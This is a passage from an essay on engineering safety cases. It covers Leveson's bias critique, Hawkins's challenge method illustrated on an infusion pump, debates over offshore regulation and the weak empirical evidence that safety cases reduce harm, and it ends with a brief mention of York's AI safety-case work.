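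A few months later, in its guidance of August 2021, the same SCSC Assurance Case Working Group responded to Leveson by name. It admitted that the charge of bias "may very well be justified", since safety cases rarely include arguments against their own claims, and compared them with a trial in which the court hears only the defence. But it thought that certifiers who looked only for danger might replace a positive bias with a negative one. It proposed that a safety case should include arguments for both the "safe" and the "unsafe" characteristics of a system. It also proposed that a case which fails to establish its top claim should still count as a success, because people learn something they need to know from it.

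The worry about negative bias is the weakest part of this argument. A false alarm usually wastes money and time, while a missed hazard can kill people, so the two may not deserve equal effort. Leveson's proposal also has a gap. Most systems that regulators examine will eventually go into service. Somebody has to decide when enough attempts to show that a system is unsafe have failed, and explaining that decision would require something very like a safety argument.

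### Hawkins's six stages

Hawkins set out to meet the charges of bias, lateness and paperwork together, and cites Leveson for all three. He adds no new notation. He takes Kelly's six-step method and makes the author stop after each level of the argument to attack it. His method has six stages:

1. Write one level of the risk argument, using the six steps.
2. Look for challenges to every part of it.
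3. Decide how to deal with each challenge.
4. Carry out those decisions, then go back to the first stage for the next level down.
5. Give the case to independent reviewers, either at the end or at milestones along the way.
6. Monitor the system in service, and update the case when something changes or new evidence turns up.

At the third stage, the developers have five options. They can rebut the challenge, change the system or the argument, or write a confidence argument. They can also ask the operators for an argument about how people will use the system, or arrange to monitor the system for problems once it is in service.

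Hawkins finds five challenges to the first level of the pump argument:

- The design document may be out of date or wrong, so that it describes a different pump from the one the factory makes. The developers respond with a confidence argument covering the engineers' qualifications, the review of the document and the way the firm manages its documents.
- A user may modify the pump. The developers rebut this. They see no credible way to alter it after it leaves the factory, and their tests show that it is tamper-proof.
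- People may not use the pump as the user's guide describes. The designers cannot settle this alone, so they add an operational claim point. The argument attached to it covers training and independent checks on how people use the pump, and some of the evidence will not exist until the pump is in service.
- The hazard log may be incomplete. The developers argue that qualified people drew it up by a rigorous process and that others reviewed it. They also set up a way for users to report new hazards.
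- Earlier pumps have revealed a hazard of allergic reactions to their materials, which the log omits. The developers add it to the log and write a fourth hazard claim, which they must now support like the other three.

The challenge about the design document undercuts the top claim. The pump on sale may well be safe, but the argument would be about a different pump. The allergy evidence is a stronger challenge because it rebuts any claim that the log was complete. Hawkins describes the developers' immediate response as rebutting the counter-evidence, but they accept it and correct their mistake. This is the best part of the example because the challenge leads to a new hazard claim early enough for the developers to choose a different material.

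### Can developers challenge their own work?

Hawkins has a good reason for asking developers to find the challenges themselves. If they leave that to a reviewer at the end, they spend the whole project thinking about why the system is safe and hear the objections when changes are expensive. He keeps the independent review as well. But at the second stage, the people who wrote the argument still look for the challenges and decide which are significant enough to record.

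In the pump example, none of the five challenges identifies electric shock, which is missing from the simplified 2025 hazard log. The developers answer the worry about an incomplete log by saying that qualified people followed a rigorous process and had it reviewed, but all of that could be true of a log with no entry for electric shock. Somebody noticed the allergy because they knew about earlier pumps, and a team without that person might have missed it too.

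Answers to challenges can also be biased. The GSN standard, which borrows from the 2011 example, treats tampering as a gap in the evidence and argues that the gap is acceptable because patients are generally responsible, nobody has reported tampering, and the pump's own checks would probably detect it. The point about the checks is reasonable, but the absence of reports is weak evidence unless somebody has been looking for tampering.

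Hawkins also writes that a team builds confidence by looking for challenges and finding nothing significant. This is true if the team looked hard, but a team that didn't will believe in the system more firmly without better grounds, which is close to the narrow sense of confirmation bias that Ladkin defended.

He suggests recording the challenges but hiding them from the main diagram, so that readers can follow the risk argument and view the objections when they want to. The compromise is sensible, although a busy regulator may never look at the objections.

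Other researchers have also made doubt central to the argument. In eliminative argumentation, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein described at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015, developers list reasons why a claim might be false or badly supported, called defeaters, and gain confidence by eliminating them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) similarly ask developers using their Assurance 2.0 approach to explore defeaters vigorously as they write, record how they resolved each one, and state the doubts that remain, since nobody can resolve them all. Hawkins's method is similar to both but is more specific about when to pause and look for challenges, while Bloomfield and Rushby also use probabilities to assess the remaining doubts. All three methods depend on developers thinking of the right objections.

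### Experiments on bias

Both sides have argued mostly from experience. The defender of safety cases in *Measurement + Control* thought that writing down one's reasons helps combat bias, because other people can then examine them. Leveson thinks that requiring an argument encourages bias. A participant who summarised the dispute in *NYTimes* called this the scientific disagreement between the two sides.

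Little research exists to settle the charge. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, wrote that researchers had shown it to be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias. His experiment examined whether an author's notation influences the structure of the argument. That is useful to know, but a well-structured argument can still omit a hazard. Ladkin had looked for research on whether confirmation bias affects people's ability to assess arguments, and found only one study that seemed to address the question. He thought the study supported his view that people who have learned to assess arguments show no systematic bias.

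No published experiment seems to compare engineers who argue that a system is safe with engineers who argue that it is unsafe. To run one, experimenters could plant known hazards in the documents for a single system, give each group one of the two tasks, and count the hazards each group reports. A third group could use Hawkins's method, which he has so far illustrated only on the simplified pump. He leaves larger examples, and trials by independent developers, to future work.

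## The dispute over regulation and evidence that safety cases work

Leveson took up the subject of safety cases because of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. She advised the presidential commission that investigated the 2010 blowout at BP's Macondo well, which destroyed the rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Many people were suggesting at the time that safety cases would solve the industry's problems. The commission recommended that the United States develop something similar to the North Sea approach, as Hopkins (2012) recounts in *Explaining "Safety Case"*. Leveson read everything she could find about safety cases and wrote her 2011 paper against adopting them.

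In her 2014 summary of the paper, Leveson listed bias alongside three more practical objections: regulators would lack the expertise to judge safety cases, the US government would not pay for enough regulators, and nobody had shown that the approach worked better than the alternatives.

### Who can judge any argument?

An inspector who enforces prescriptive rules knows in advance what to check, but one who assesses safety cases must be able to judge whatever argument and methods of analysis a company chooses. Leveson knew few people who could do this well, and did not consider herself one of them. She also doubted that such people would work for government wages.

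A European regulator had told her that the systems in his industry were becoming too complex for his staff to understand, so they accepted the applicants' probability calculations. When she asked how they could tell whether the calculations were even reasonable if they did not understand the designs, he had no answer.

According to her figures, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as oil rigs. Norway had about 100 people, all educated to master's level or the equivalent, auditing 105 installations. The United States had only about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations.

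Andrew Hopkins, an Australian academic who supports their use, agrees with her about what safety cases require. He thinks governments make a serious mistake when they pass the legislation but neglect the regulator, because approval then becomes a formality. He wants regulators who can talk to company risk managers as equals, which means paying them much more. He was not optimistic about the United States, where the head of the offshore regulator had reportedly said, "We will do very few audits ourselves."

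Hopkins concluded that the United States should build a better regulator, but Leveson concluded that it never would. She has a good argument against adopting safety cases without funding a better regulator. But her figures also count against prescriptive regulation, which she thought needed fewer people. Inspectors with nearly 60 installations each will miss a lot whatever rules they enforce, and the Macondo blowout happened under a prescriptive regime.

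Les Chambers, the railway engineer who had questioned Leveson about bias, expected less of regulators. In their exchange, he wrote that a regulator was unlikely to find problems hidden in the details under any system, and should concentrate on gross departures from good practice. This would make the regulator's job easier, but the public would then learn much less from a regulator's acceptance of a safety case.

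### A way round the rules?

After her paper came out, Leveson received many calls from government employees, company lawyers and engineers. She reported in 2014 that some of the US companies promoting safety cases saw them as a way to avoid strict procedural standards. These companies seemed to think they could write anything they wanted in a safety case, use any design features they liked, and save the time and money they spent on hazard analysis. She said most were in industries without a good safety culture. She presented this as personal experience and did not name the companies.

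Her 2011 paper had also linked the interest in performance-based rules to pressure from the companies being certified. Peter Wilkinson objected to this in a review of the paper, written in December 2011 and revised in March 2014. Wilkinson was hardly neutral, but he knew the history well. He had helped to develop the British offshore regime at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in the 1990s, and then became the principal "architect" of Australia's offshore safety authority. He replied that Britain adopted offshore safety cases because Lord Cullen's inquiry concluded that prescription alone was not enough, and that companies had found them neither cheap nor easy. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) supports him on cost, estimating that the industry would have spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on compliance by the end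 of that year.

Wilkinson also pointed out that Cullen had wanted both rules and goals, and that Britain and Australia have both. Chambers had worked on an underground railway whose standards prescribed the engineering process and also required a safety case. Leveson replied that she did not mean a final report on prescribed work when she spoke of a safety case. Her objection was to goal-based regulation. This narrows her criticism considerably, because a country can require a safety case and keep its strict procedures.

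Companies can also get around prescriptive rules. Hopkins describes how, in 2009, after the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the US workplace-safety regulator proposed to fine BP a further $87 million, partly because its existing relief valves did not meet an industry standard. BP's lawyers answered that the standard was only a "recommended practice" and that most American refineries did not meet it either. Hopkins argues that this technicality would not have helped BP under a general duty to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable, because the question would have been whether BP had done all it reasonably could.

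### Submarines, airliners and oil rigs

Leveson's favourite example of safety without safety cases is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. According to her testimony on offshore drilling, published as MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the Navy had been losing a submarine every two or three years until USS Thresher sank in 1963. It then set up SUBSAFE, and she said it had lost none in the 48 years since. Her claim is slightly too broad, because USS Scorpion sank in 1968. Scorpion was not certified under SUBSAFE, and the programme's excellent record is usually claimed only for submarines that were.

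Wilkinson thought submarines were a poor comparison. One organisation runs the whole American fleet, which has only a few classes of vessel, so it can write detailed rules that fit them all. Many companies run offshore installations, which range from floating drilling rigs to steel production platforms, and even platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment. He has a point, but it mainly shows that SUBSAFE would be hard to copy offshore. The programme still shows that an organisation can manage a very dangerous technology well without a safety case.

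Leveson's most contentious claim, made in 2011, was that some industries with safety cases and goal-based rules had "experienced much higher accident rates, such as offshore oil exploration and production". Wilkinson complained that she gave no source and that the published North Sea data did not support the claim.

Those data are weak evidence for or against safety cases. The HSE figures he cited start in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore regime began, so they do not allow a before-and-after comparison. He also admits that ordinary injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Even if offshore oil has more accidents than other industries, that may be because drilling is more dangerous. The useful comparison would be between similar installations with and without safety cases.

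Leveson wrote in January 2014 that linking countries' accident rates to how they regulate safety was "dicey at best". Three days later, she noted that the industries with the best accident statistics, such as civil aviation, use prescriptive regulation. Her caution about comparing countries also applies to this comparison of industries.

### The British evidence

HSE's 1995 evaluation is the most detailed of the early British studies. It covered 13 installations whose safety cases gave figures for risk before and after planned improvements. On those figures, the expected number of deaths across all 13 would fall from 4 a year to about 1.2, a cut of 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction.

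These figures are the companies' predictions, not counts of actual deaths. HSE also thought it unlikely that the regulations alone were responsible, because companies had been making their own changes since Piper Alpha. When researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report. The researchers also surveyed 1,102 offshore workers, 72% of whom said that compulsory safety cases made them more confident that risks were being managed or reduced. Their confidence doesn't show that the risks were lower, since the RAF was wrongly confident about the Nimrod.

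HSE's records of its own assessments are more persuasive. By March 1995 its assessors had raised 13 issues that companies had to resolve before HSE would accept their safety cases, and 575 more that might have prevented acceptance. Companies responded by fitting new equipment, analysing hazards more rigorously and improving the fire protection of escape routes. This supports Wilkinson's main answer to the charge of bias, that a strong regulator challenges the company's argument. Leveson could fairly reply that these improvements depended on having a regulator like Britain's.

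In 2003 Vectra, a consultancy, reviewed the literature on the perceived benefits and disadvantages of the British regime. Wilkinson was disappointed that Leveson had not quoted more of this review. Vectra found good support for the view that the regulations improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, largely because companies had to review their operations systematically, which some had never done before. Views about safety culture were mixed but generally positive. Some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost, and one or two cases suggested that the expense could make it uneconomic to continue operating. These findings are perceptions and, like the Nimrod accident, they do not show whether hazard analysis alone would have been enough.

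A 2006 study for HSE looked at whether the new regulations of 1999 had affected major accidents at onshore chemical sites. Hopkins quotes its finding of "no direct evidence" that the regulations were reducing the risk. The researchers added that they would not expect statistically robust evidence, because such accidents are rare.

Suppose an industry has one disaster every 20 years on average, and new regulations halve the rate. If disasters happen independently, the chance of 20 years without one rises from about 37% to about 61%. So two decades without a disaster would be weak evidence that the regulations had worked, and a single disaster would be weak evidence that they had failed. Companies also change their equipment, managers and owners over that time, which could affect the disaster rate too.

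Hopkins falls back on expert opinion, including that of Wilkinson, who says that governments cannot wait for historians to decide. He also cites Fitzgerald and Breen, who argued in 2010 that safety cases work when applied properly and that the legitimate criticisms are all about implementation. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at York, answered this kind of defence well in the 2014 mailing-list discussion with Leveson. If a car is very safe below 40 miles an hour but everybody drives it at 50, he wrote, at some point its defenders have to stop calling it a safe car. Rae saw no reason why a properly used safety case should be worse than prescription, but he was not convinced that any industry, except possibly rail, used them properly all the time.

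### What York's researchers concede

Kelly accepted the criticism about evidence too. He co-wrote *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), which examined how six British industries used safety cases: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. Early in 2011, specialists in each industry quickly reviewed its literature, and two other experts checked each review. The team then tested its findings at a workshop with people from industry and healthcare. The team acknowledged that such quick reviews could miss information or introduce bias.

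They found that industries had adopted safety cases because it seemed obvious that explaining safety reasoning was better than leaving it implicit. Nobody had shown empirically that regulation with safety cases was more effective than regulation without them. They noted, as Leveson had, that regulators certify airliners without safety cases and that the accident rate is extremely low. They also shared her worry about overstretched regulators, who often had no clear criteria for what counts as a compelling case.

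The railways show how hard it is to measure the effect of safety cases. British rail accidents were already falling before privatisation in the 1990s, when the industry also had to start writing safety cases, and they kept falling afterwards. Sujan and colleagues thought the safety cases had probably helped to maintain the trend while the industry was being broken up. They may be right, but accidents might have kept falling without them.

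The authors suggested using safety cases in hospitals to set out the risks, not as a regulatory tool for demonstrating that a service is acceptably safe. This is close to what Haddon-Cave wanted from his "Risk Cases", and it gives the writer of a safety case less of a conclusion to defend.

Five years later, Habli and colleagues more bluntly called the evidence for the value of safety cases poor and warned that, without better evidence, the field risked "a crisis of legitimacy". They pointed out that few safety activities have a proven effect, so it is unfair to single out safety cases. But a safety case uses money and effort that a company could spend on something else, so its supporters need to show that it is the better use.

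They began with seven claims that Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill had collected in a 2017 report for NASA. The claims concern assurance cases, which apply the same kind of argument to security and other properties as well as safety:

1. They succeed where they are suitable.
2. They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
3. They allocate responsibility better than earlier practice did.
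4. They organise information more effectively.
5. They deal with modern problems of certification.
6. They offer a more efficient route to certification.
7. They give a practical and robust way to establish due diligence.

None of these is a direct claim that fewer people will be hurt. The first is nearly true by definition, and the last could be true of a document that protects the company in court without helping its customers. Rinehart and colleagues relied on existing literature and interviews with practitioners, so the list is better evidence of what supporters believe than that they are right.

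Habli and colleagues thought the claims were too broad to test. Graydon had proposed more specific hypotheses in 2020, each stating that one form of argument gives a particular person more of some benefit than an alternative does. Habli and colleagues objected that these hypotheses leave out the type of system and the setting, which may matter more than the form of the argument.

They proposed that researchers describe rival accounts of how a safety case changes what engineers do, including some unflattering ones, and look for evidence that separates them. On one account, engineers who write an argument find contradictions in it, tell the designers, and get the design changed. On another, the writing takes up the safety team's time and gives everyone a false sense of security. A researcher who follows a project could record each contradiction and see whether anybody acts on it, which would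 be far quicker than waiting for accidents. This might also show that the effect depends on circumstances, such as whether the designers respect the people writing the safety case.

Their main example is aircraft software. One team would write a safety case in GSN, another would keep a detailed hazard log, and a third would produce the documents that the aviation software standard requires. Researchers would compare how well each team understood and controlled the ways software could contribute to a hazard, and then count software-related safety events over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggested that a more rigorous argument might add very little for a familiar braking system but might reduce safety events for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. They admitted that the full study would be expensive and that industry might not pay for it. Case studies of real projects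 would be more practical.

York's researchers have since applied safety cases to artificial intelligence more generally. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and others set out an argument for AI systems ranging from narrow tools to general-purpose models. They ask developers to consider the whole system in the setting where people will use it, and to match the effort to the risk, which is a sensible answer to the complaint that safety cases treat trivial and catastrophic hazards alike. However, they support the argument with illustrative examples, and according to the 2021 paper, such examples can explain a method but cannot show that it works in practice.
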